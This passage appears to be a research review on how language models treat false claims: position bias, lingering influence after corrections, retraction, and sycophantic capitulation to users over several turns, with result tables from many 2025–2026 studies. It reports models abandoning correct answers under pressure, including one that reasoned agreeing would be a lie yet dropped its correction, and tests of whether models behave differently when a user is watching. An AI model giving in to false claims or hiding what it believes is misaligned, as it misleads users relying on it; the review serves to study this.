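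The evidence better supports a weaker form of the argument, that causal masking pushes models towards early text without making primacy inevitable. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two kinds of model to recall lists. The one that produced its output strictly in sequence strongly favoured the start of the list, while T5, a transformer that can read its input in both directions, didn't.

Other parts of the design favour recent text. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), masking favours early positions more with each layer, but common ways of encoding word order partly offset this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds that stronger residual connections, which carry each token's own information from layer to layer, favour recent text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured four small models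 and found that the influence of the first tokens peaked in early layers, while that of the latest tokens grew until the last layer.

Whether the earlier or later claim wins depends on the model and the task. Naphade found a small primacy effect in Llama-3.1-70B, which was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage supporting it came before the opposing one. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, found the opposite. They gave seven open-weight models a written summary and a series of measurements that supported opposite predictions, only one of which was correct. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last. Order mattered much more for the written summaries than for the numbers, which influenced the models in either position.

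Wu and colleagues' first theorem defines primacy in a way that includes recency effects like this one, so these effects are consistent with the theorem. But they contradict the ordinary meaning of the claim, that whatever comes first must win. If a false claim wins in a chat because it came earlier, causal masking may have contributed, but the transformer's design doesn't make that outcome inevitable.

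Carletti and colleagues also compared how models responded to dates and to explicit information about data quality. In some prompts, the two sources covered different periods and the more recent one was correct. In others, a note described the observations behind the summary as incomplete or corrupted, or half of the measurements were missing. The models followed the dates more consistently than the signs of unreliability. When a forecasting tool contradicted the observations it had supposedly analysed, the models often relied too heavily on its forecast, which was always wrong in this test.

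## What remains of a false claim after it is corrected

A correction states which of two conflicting claims is false, so a model's choice of the false one is harder to excuse after a correction than when the claims only conflict. People often keep using a false claim after it has been corrected, and the experiments that established this suggest how to test models for the same behavior.

### The warehouse fire

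In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. A control group learned straight away that the closet was empty and never read about the paint. Both groups recalled the text about equally well, but those who had read the false report referred to it more often when they explained the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

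An immediate correction worked no better than a late one, so the effect can't come only from conclusions people drew before the correction and failed to revise. The false claim kept its influence when it helped explain the fire, but not when the messages mentioned it in passing. Offering another plausible cause weakened the effect. Warnings also help, but in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people still relied somewhat on the false claim after a detailed explanation of the effect.

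In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers, who answered six questions by dividing ten points among four explanations. Those who had read the false report gave the explanations based on it an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 in the control group. An even split would have given them 15. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 found in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.08 and 1.29.

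An earlier replication, in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019), found no difference between the groups. Its control group never read the false report, but it did read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. Mentioning the paint may have been enough to bring it to mind. Since corrections tend to repeat the claim, a good experiment separates the effect of mentioning the claim from the effect of first stating it as fact.

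### What would count as the same effect in a model

People usually rely less on a false claim after it is corrected, but often still more than people who never read the claim, as *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* points out. To show the same effect, a model has to acknowledge the correction and still lean towards the false claim in later answers more than it does in a matching chat where nobody made the claim.

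In the wedding chat, the model might agree that antibiotics don't cure flu, then include the trip to get them when the user asks for a plan for the week. To count as persistence, the errors must also lean toward the false claim. If a correction makes a model drop right answers as readily as wrong ones, the model is unstable, but the false claim hasn't persisted.

Models can acknowledge that a fact has changed and still fail to use the new information. *STALE* (2026) describes models that identify outdated information when asked about it directly, but go along with a request that assumes it is still true. In that test, where the conflict is never stated openly, Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 22.4%. But the outdated facts had once been true, so these scores don't measure the influence of a false claim.

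### A corrected weekday

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, made the comparison with a baseline, using 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Each text was followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured how probable each day was as the next word. In the control texts, the first sentence was about something else ("The dinner is on Thursday"), so the model still read the word "Thursday", but not as the day of the meeting. The pull of the false day is the difference between the two versions:

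$$\text{pull} = \left[\ln\frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{corrected}} - \left[\ln\frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{control}}$$

In eight of nine open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the pull toward the wrong day multiplied its odds by about 1.8 to 10 (0.6 to 2.3 in log-odds). The exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the wrong day.

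A pull of this size does not necessarily change the answer. If the odds of Thursday were 1 to 1,000 in the control text, even the largest pull would raise them only to about 1 to 100. Ding's conclusion that eight of nine models "still prefer" a false value after it is corrected therefore goes further than these figures support. The figures show that the false day keeps some influence, which could matter when the evidence for the right answer is weaker than an explicit correction in the previous sentence.

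A false claim can still influence a model's output after it is corrected, because causal masking prevents the correction from changing the internal states the model has already computed for the claim. Later tokens can draw on both the claim and the correction.

Ding demonstrated this with sentences that mislead the reader about their grammar, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Until the word "ran", the deer seems to be what the man hunted. After reading such a sentence, models were more likely to treat the noun in a similar new sentence as an object. The effect was 76% as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object. Ding replaced the models' internal states for "the deer" with those from a version that has a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. This left 37% of the effect on average, and almost none of it in the two largest models.

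In most models, the corrected weekday influenced the answer by a different route. When Ding stopped the answer from attending to the false sentence, the pull toward the false value stayed the same in six of the nine models, because later tokens, including those of the correction itself, carried that value forward. In the other three, including the two largest, at least half of the pull came directly from the false sentence. In both cases, removing the false statement and rerunning the model on the remaining text should work better than adding a correction, at least if nothing else in the chat repeats the claim.

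### Dropping a conclusion along with one of its reasons

A model can also change too much in response to a correction. Suppose the user has mentioned in the chat that the bridesmaid with flu is having trouble breathing. When the user withdraws the claim about antibiotics, that removes one reason for the doctor's visit, but the breathing trouble is reason enough to keep the appointment. A model that cancels it has rejected the false claim but still got the plan wrong, perhaps with worse consequences than if it had ignored the correction.

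Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this in two stages. The model first answers a question *q* from the evidence $E_0$. The user then withdraws part of that evidence, *R*, and asks again. The right answer is now

$$y_1 = f\big(\text{Cl}(E_0 \setminus R),\, q\big)$$

where Cl stands for everything that follows from the remaining evidence and *f* selects the answer to the question.

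In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right answer because B has the highest score. In a second version of each problem, someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

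Ten open models all gave the right answer at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Correct when the answer should stay (%) | Correct when the answer should change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.2 | 99.9 |
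| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1 | 100.0 |

A model that ignored the withdrawal would get everything right in the first column and everything wrong in the second. Qwen3-14B does nearly the reverse, apparently treating the withdrawal of B's priority as a reason to reject B. Confusing "we no longer know that B has priority" with "B doesn't have priority" can't explain this, because B wins on points in both cases. When Park and colleagues let the models reason briefly, accuracy rose to 74.5% where the answer should stay the same, but some replies compared only the other two candidates, leaving out the original one.

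In this task, the models kept a wrong answer at most 6.9% of the time. They had more trouble changing their answers in a test of tracking where people and things are. There they were right 56.4% of the time when the answer should change and 64.5% when it should stay the same. The 43.6% they got wrong when the answer should change includes new wrong answers as well as old answers they kept, and they had answered only 76.1% of these questions correctly before the withdrawal. In two tests of formal logic, they did worse when the answer should stay the same than when it should change.

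Park and colleagues tested prompts to reconsider on five models and four tasks, and found that they hardly helped. In cases where the answer should stay the same, asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, a general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points, and asking them to verify the previous answer raised it by 0.8 points. The request to verify also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in cases where the answer should change.

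Training helped far more, raising Qwen3-14B's score on the candidate task from 17.1% to 99.8% in cases where the answer should stay the same. The same training improved the five models by an average of only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks, so they may mostly have learned how this kind of problem works. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may handle withdrawals better.

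### Misleading a model and correcting it

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested whether models drop wrong answers as easily as right ones. A model answered a multiple-choice question, read short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and then answered again. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split. In a split, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

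Qu and colleagues tested four open models on 2,500 questions. The first two columns of figures show the share of right answers that the models changed to wrong ones, which the researchers call harmful revision. The last two show the share of wrong answers that the models corrected, or beneficial revision.

| Model | Abandoned, peers split (%) | Abandoned, peers all wrong (%) | Repaired, peers split (%) | Repaired, peers all right (%) |
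|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When a model's peers were unanimously wrong, the rate at which it changed correct answers to wrong ones rose by 47.3 percentage points. When they were unanimously right, the rate at which it corrected wrong answers rose by only 18.8 points.

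The comparison exaggerates the asymmetry because the split condition already favors the right answer, which has three votes. Unanimous right peers add only three more, while unanimous wrong peers remove those three and give six votes to an answer that had at most one. Qwen adopted the unanimous answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, yet by this measure it looks more than twice as easy to mislead as to correct. For Mistral, the asymmetry is reversed.

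Without the split condition, the overall gap shrinks to 62.9% against 51.5%. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from the questions, since those a model got wrong at first are probably harder. The scoring may also contribute, because any wrong answer counts as a harmful revision, while a beneficial revision has to give the correct answer.

When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral and Llama changed about 44%. No peer had proposed another answer, so these changes came from the models' own instability. Asking the models to reflect after the second answer made them less likely to change any answer, including wrong ones.

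### Answers that later clues rule out

Peers in that experiment give no reasons, so a model can't tell from their messages who is right. In the video test from *The Cost of Conversation*, the evidence itself rules out an answer. The models see 24 frames of each video and get clues such as "It collides with something blue". The table shows what they did when a new clue refuted their previous answer:

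| Model | Repeated the refuted answer (%) | Gave an answer that fitted all clues so far (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 14.7 | 53.8 | 31.5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 20.7 | 61.7 | 17.6 |
| o3 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.4 | 38.9 | 31.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30.5 | 44.2 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.5 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 63.2 | 14.8 | 22.0 |

The last column, which is the remainder, shows that a model can abandon a refuted answer without finding one that works. GPT-5.4 repeated its refuted answers least often, but Grok-4.3 found a working answer more often.

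The more times in a row models had given a wrong answer, the less likely they were to change it. On average, they changed a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after giving it once and 23.5% after giving it at least four times in a row. Hard questions produce longer runs of wrong answers, so this pattern doesn't prove that repetition itself makes models less likely to change an answer.

A test with planted answers gives better evidence. The researchers replaced all of a model's earlier replies with either one repeated wrong answer or the word "Noted." and then asked for a final answer. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 15.7% of the time after the wrong answers and 47.1% after the neutral replies. GPT-4.1 was right 46.0% and 55.1% of the time, respectively. The questions and clues were the same in both conditions, so the wrong answers must have caused the difference, even though the clues ruled those answers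 out.

Telling a model that its earlier answer was wrong had mixed results. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 40.0%, but GPT-4.1's only from 46.7% to 49.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 15% without a correction, 16% with one, and 37% when the researchers hid its earlier replies instead. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore earlier answers didn't help.

The rates of repetition probably don't carry over to text. In the video task, a model has to recognise what happens in the video to see that a clue refutes its answer, so one that misses a collision may repeat its answer without recognising the contradiction. Written chats usually don't have this problem. The harm from earlier replies very likely does carry over, since Laban and colleagues found that early guesses made later answers worse in text, and Şenol improved text answers by deleting the model's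 replies.

The video tests also suggest that the harm arises because the models' own replies made them rely less on the evidence in the video. When seven models had all the clues in one message, greying out the frames that contained the evidence, rather than the same number of other frames, lowered their scores by an average of 15.0 points. The drop was only 5.7 points when the models' own replies were in the context, and 13.7 points when those replies were deleted.

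### When a model takes back its own answer

A model sometimes corrects itself without prompting. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when this happens in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", started the model's reply with a wrong answer it had given earlier ("Hillary Clinton"), and let it continue. They used only answers that the model could recognise as wrong, because when asked separately it gave a different birthplace or profession.

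Llama-3.1-8B took back 25.8% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 14.8% on another. The other two models took back between 1.5% and 13.2%. To look for an internal signal that predicts these retractions, Yang and Jia trained a probe on 2,400 unrelated questions and answers to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden state. They call the probe's output the model's "belief" in an answer. On the new questions, the probe was poor at identifying wrong answers but much better at predicting which ones the model would take back. Models mostly retracted answers with low belief scores.

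To test whether the signal causes retraction, they used the same method as Assefa and Cho to shift the models' hidden states along the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers. Shifting them towards the average for right answers brought retractions close to zero, and shifting them the other way raised retractions to more than 70%. The test sets also contained right answers, so the second shift probably made the models retract some of those too. The signal therefore controls whether a model retracts an answer, regardless of whether the retraction is justified. Further training made retractions more accurate, mainly by making the signal match the facts more closely.

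If the same signal matters when a user corrects a false claim, and the correction fails to lower it, the model's reply might contain a polite acknowledgement and little else. Yang and Jia didn't test this, since nobody corrects the model in their experiments. They also left out reasoning models, whose output often includes interruptions such as "Wait, no, that's not right".

### Persistence and instability

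Only two of these results on models come from matched comparisons, which test nearly the same text with and without the false value. In both Ding's corrected weekdays and the planted answers in the video chats, the false value pulled later answers towards it or made them less accurate. The repeated video answers and the rarity of unprompted retraction are consistent with this effect, but poor vision or a habit of stopping after the answer could explain some of them. Park and colleagues mostly found the opposite failure, in which a correction has too much effect, and Qu and colleagues found that many answers change under slight pressure, whether they are right or wrong.

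A full equivalent of the warehouse fire experiment would have a model acknowledge a correction and then answer questions that depend only indirectly on the false claim. Its answers would be compared with those from a second chat in which nobody made the claim. Ding's models only had to complete a sentence about the corrected fact itself, and the planted answers were presented as the model's own.

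## Users who press a false claim over several turns

A user can also "correct" a model that was right. Suppose the model in the wedding chat explains that antibiotics don't act on flu, and the user replies that everyone knows they do. If she offers no new evidence but keeps insisting until the model agrees, the model has shown factual sycophancy.

One explanation for this sycophancy is that developers train chat models on human approval. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model learns to write replies that the second model rates highly. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that both people and these rating models gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed the user. If the user is mistaken, this training rewards the chat model for agreeing. The chat models of 2023 are obsolete, but researchers still commonly explain sycophancy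 this way.

### How tests apply pressure and count a change of answer

The simplest tests challenge the model once after it answers, for example with "Are you sure?" Others use a fixed script of several challenges. In some of the most recent tests, a second language model plays the user and adapts each challenge to the tested model's last reply.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, used gentler pressure. Their test starts with a medical question and two options, one right and one wrong. If the model chooses correctly, each later turn suggests another wrong option, until the model switches or the options run out. The score after *T* turns is the share of the *n* questions on which the model has given the right answer every time:

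$$\text{score}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h_{k,1}\, h_{k,2} \cdots h_{k,T}$$

Here $h_{k,t}$ is 1 if the model's answer to question *k* at turn *t* is right and 0 if it isn't. Once the model switches to a wrong answer, the product stays zero, so the score can never rise. A model with a constant 10% chance of switching on each turn would score 90% after one turn and 35% after ten, even though it would be no easier to sway at the end than at the start.

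On each of three sets of questions, at least 14 of the 17 models scored lower at the end than when they saw all the options at once. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 percentage points on a set of difficult clinical cases, but it lost 29.5 when the researchers removed the right option and it had to keep answering "none of the above". Models that gave up "none of the above" often adopted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which suggests that they weren't comparing the options very carefully.

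### Up to 25 turns of argument

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated user up to 25 turns to talk a model out of a correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, never conceding and making a new one-sentence argument each turn. It could choose from 23 types of fallacy or simply disagree. Of the 200 opening questions, half assume something false and half assume a stereotype.

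Claude Sonnet 5 also scored every reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). A reply counts as a collapse only if the model asserts the false claim as generally true in its own voice. In one conversation, the user believes that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explains that the sensors detect metal and still holds firm at turn 9, but gives in at turn 12.

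The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by a given turn:

| Model | False assumption, turn 5 | False assumption, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

In a few of the collapses on false assumptions (2 to 8 per model), the model didn't state the correct position even in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may make its own results look better.

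These percentages can't fall either, because a conversation ends at its first collapse, but they do show that a five-turn test misses many failures. The collapse rate among the conversations that survived each stage gives a rough idea of whether a model becomes more likely to give in as the user persists. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 25% of the false-assumption conversations in the first five turns, in 27% of the remaining ones in the next five, and in 17% of those still going in the last five. Gemini 3.1 Pro did get worse at first, collapsing in 51 of 100 conversations by turn 5 and in 42 of the other 49 by turn 10. After turn 10, the rate among surviving conversations fell for all four models. The questions on which the models were easiest to sway had already dropped out by then, so the lower rate doesn't mean the models became firmer. Still, most of the increase in the cumulative percentages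 seems to come from giving the user more attempts.

The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If it misclassified a firm reply as a collapse 1% of the time, it would wrongly end 22% of 25-turn conversations. The true error rate was probably lower, at least early on, since GPT-5.6 Terra had no collapses in the first five turns on stereotypes. The strict definition of collapse also lets some bad replies pass. When the user claimed that Vietnamese people are generally thieves, one reply advised the user to act as if everyone in the country were "out to get you". It scored 1 out of 4 but didn't count as a collapse because it didn't endorse the stereotype outright.

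The type of pressure mattered at least as much as the number of turns. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 20% of the false-assumption conversations when the simulated user followed a fixed script, and in 50% when the user could adapt. Appeals to emotion preceded a weaker reply 44.3% of the time, appeals to credibility 25.6%, plain disagreement 21.6% and faulty logic 20.0%. The simulated user picked its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model's replies were already weakening. Still, faulty logic apparently had no more effect than plain disagreement.

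Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that four of the models wrote before the replies in which they collapsed. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and question type. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues conclude that models choose to please the user. The traffic-light example supports this, but a correct fact can also appear in the reasoning because the model stated it in earlier replies.

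### Why failures come late

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 scenarios that are more ordinary than a 25-turn cross-examination, each with five messages from a simulated user and five replies. In an example used to explain the scoring, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. A good reply says that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the user then writes "I need you to take my side" and the model starts calling the delay deliberate, it fails. If the user instead provides a verified message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose, the model should change its view.

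In the 390 scenarios about sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of the time, GPT-6-Astra 27.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 49.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. These rates overstate how often ordinary chats go wrong, because the researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and preferred the one on which another model failed. The scenarios cover flattery and unfair blame as well as false claims. On average, models failed 57% of the scenarios about family and friends and 30% of those about science and technology.

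For each failure, the judge model quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Only 6% of the quoted sentences were in the first reply, and 94% came later. An even spread would put 20% in each reply:

| Kind of failure | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Gave way to pressure | 2% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
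| First judgement favoured the user | 17% | 18% | 16% | 21% | 28% |

(The last two rows include conversations in which the model had an instruction to prioritise accuracy.)

This finding can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of pressure, because the pressure also builds over the five messages. The simulated user follows a plan that adds arguments, personal details and insistence, so the model has little to give way to in its first reply. Failures that come from a biased first judgement need no pressure, and they are spread fairly evenly over the first three replies. The quoted sentence also isn't always the first sign of failure. If a model leans towards the user in its first reply and says the same thing more strongly in its fifth, the failure counts as late. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on single-message tests.

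A system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy lowered Gemini's failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. It also made replies colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, the share in which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what the user had said about their feelings or situation rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. With a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9% and its coldness rate was 0.9%, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

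### Long conversations without a persistent user

To separate the effects of length and content, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, put 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns of other conversation before each of 999 yes-or-no questions. Some of these turns were procedural, some discussed related topics, and some used vague, made-up terms. A fourth kind was also designed to push the model towards the wrong answer. The models could reply "I don't know".

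In all three small models, accuracy rose as procedural turns were added, so length alone did no harm. With misleading turns, only Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate. Its decline was slight, less than a fifth as steep as its improvement with procedural turns, but it also said "I don't know" less often, so more of its errors came without any warning. Phi-4-mini became somewhat more accurate as misleading turns accumulated, and DeepSeek-7B's accuracy showed no clear change. Both said "I don't know" more often.

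These models are weak by current standards, and DeepSeek-7B answered only 14% of the questions correctly with no prior conversation, so some of the improvement may just reflect a better grasp of the task. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that a conversation's length alone makes models easier to mislead.

### One challenge after the answer

Two studies from August 2026 compare a false claim in the user's first message with the same claim made after the model has answered. Both call the second condition "multi-turn", but in it the user challenges the model only once.

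Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. The user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and either gave no evidence for the false claim or cited a fake journal article or an expert consensus based on fake guidelines. Overall, the models endorsed 2.53% of false claims made in the first message and 6.99% of those made to challenge the model's answer. The second figure includes only cases in which the model had first answered correctly, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the increase.

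Fake evidence had opposite effects in the two conditions. These are the percentages of cases in which the models gave in:

| Support for the false claim | In the first message | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 8.69 |
| A fake article | 2.53 | 6.63 |
| Fake guidelines and consensus | 3.08 | 5.67 |

This may be because a citation gives the model something to check. When users challenged an answer with fake evidence, 24.1% of the reasoning in two reasoning models dealt with the user's claim and its support, compared with 18.2% when everything arrived at once. In one case, Qwen3-235B recognised a citation as implausible when it came as a challenge, but accepted it when it came with the question and invented an author and a study design for it.

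The reversal doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5-72B gave in to 7.9% of challenges without evidence, 12.6% of those with a fake article and 7.9% of those with fake guidelines. Even with fake guidelines, a challenge made after the model had answered succeeded more often on average than the same claim in a first message, so a user who invents sources late in a chat can still get a false answer.

Models were more likely to give in to users who claimed expertise. After the model had answered, the odds that it would give in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times as high for a medical student, but only 1.23 times as high for a nurse. Some deference to a physician is reasonable, but it is hard to see why a student should count for more than a nurse. Even with the verified answer in the system prompt, the models gave in to 6.3% of the challenges. Ping and colleagues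 also found much larger differences between questions than between models, so a benchmark's choice of questions can affect its results more than the choice of model.

The other study had a more mixed result. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, asked five models about pictures of clocks, tissue samples, maths problems and people. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then counted how often its answer changed to the user's wrong one:

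| Model | Claim in the first message (%) | Claim after the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0 | 23.6 |

Grok was less vulnerable to the user's false claim when it had already given an answer, Claude and Gemini were more vulnerable, and the other models changed little. On three of the four image sets, signs of sycophancy in the reasoning were less common after an earlier answer, averaged across the models. On the fourth set, which showed tissue samples, they rose from 63.6% to 71.1% on average and from 76.4% to 95.7% for Claude. The tissue questions were yes-or-no, so any change of answer meant agreeing with the user, and some of the apparent sycophancy could be due to unstable answers.

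Flatly stating the wrong answer was the most effective form of pressure. In first messages it succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for claiming authority and 39.8% for appealing to what other people think. For most models, expressing strong confidence worked least well. This fits slightly poorly with the approval explanation, because a flat statement reveals less about what the user wants to hear than declaring a firm belief does.

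In an earlier test that drew on the same collection of medical questions as Ping and colleagues, Fanous and colleagues (2025) found more sycophancy when the user made the claim before the model answered. So models are not consistently easier or harder to sway once they have committed to an answer.

### What a model knows about the user

Chat applications increasingly give models a summary of the user's earlier conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 US students to use a chatbot for two weeks. The students averaged about 90 queries, each in a single continuous conversation. The researchers then had five models respond to posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measured how often the responses assigned no fault to the poster. The models received no context, an invented conversation,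 a student's real conversation, or a short profile based on that student's conversation.

The short profiles had the largest effect on three of the models. They increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the real conversations but didn't change significantly with the profiles. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, didn't change significantly with either.

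Invented conversations unrelated to the participants still made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9% more agreeable, so knowledge of the user can't explain the whole increase. The study also concerns personal advice, which often has no factually correct answer, and it covers two weeks of everyday questions rather than the very long chats in which models have reinforced users' delusions. It did not test whether a memory profile makes a model more likely to accept a claim like the one about antibiotics.

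Jain and colleagues measured a second effect, in which a model's explanations of political topics come to reflect the user's views. The effect increased only when the model could infer those views. Participants said that GPT-4.1 mini understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%.

### The same false claim from someone else

In all these tests a user pushes the claim, so they can't show whether it matters that the claim comes from a user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues kept the claim the same and changed who made it. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took exam questions that the model being tested had answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of the wrong option that another model ranked most plausible.

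Claims attributed to someone else often influenced models more than the user's own claims, the opposite of what would be expected if models agreed with users to please them. Models adopted a wrong answer far more often when a sentence attributed it to a professor, a textbook or several independent experts than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named it. A lookup tool that returned the wrong answer was especially persuasive, and a user who only reported that a tool had returned it persuaded most models nearly as well. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's.

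Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or an unnamed person.

The researchers also gave the source a track record, saying that it had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed it more often as this figure rose. How much should it matter? Suppose a question has ten options, a source is right with probability *p*, and its errors fall evenly on the other nine. Its endorsement should then multiply the odds of the option it names, relative to any other, by

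$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/9} = \frac{9p}{1-p}$$

This gives 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 for one that is right half the time, and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. A model that assigns its own answer 30 times the probability of the suggested one should keep its answer in the first two cases and switch in the third, even if the source is wrong. Some of the errors in this experiment were therefore reasonable responses to a claim that the researchers had made look reliable. A user's bare "I believe" deserves much less weight. Shapira and colleagues use the term **in-context updating** for any revision of an answer in light of information in the conversation, whether or not the revision is warranted. They locate the failure, sycophancy, in updating that gives the user's word more weight than it should have.

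This makes the comparison of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 more informative. Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that could tell right from wrong would have adopted half. Opus 5 adopted 27% of the suggestions from credible sources, so it must have rejected at least 23 of every 50 correct ones. Sonnet 5 adopted 98%, so it must have accepted at least 48 of every 50 wrong ones. Neither model was good at distinguishing correct suggestions from wrong ones, although Opus 5 adopted far fewer of the user's suggestions (21%, against 78% for Sonnet 5).

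### When the user can't see the answer

A user both makes the claim and reads the reply. To separate these roles, the researchers told the models in some trials that the user would see the answer and could respond to it, and in others that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual accuracy.

The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models might have ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the reply. They also had the models choose between an option that earned points only if the user saw the reply and one that earned a fixed number of points either way. In some versions the best choice depended on who would see the reply, so the researchers could check that the models used this information.

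This null result is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to a watching user, at least on exam questions that they had to answer with a single letter. It doesn't rule out that approval helped create the behaviour during training. If training rewarded agreement over years of model development, the models could have learned a fixed habit of giving users' claims too much weight, whether or not anyone was watching. Both conditions also emphasised accuracy, which may have suppressed any effect of the audience.

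### Removing a thousand weights

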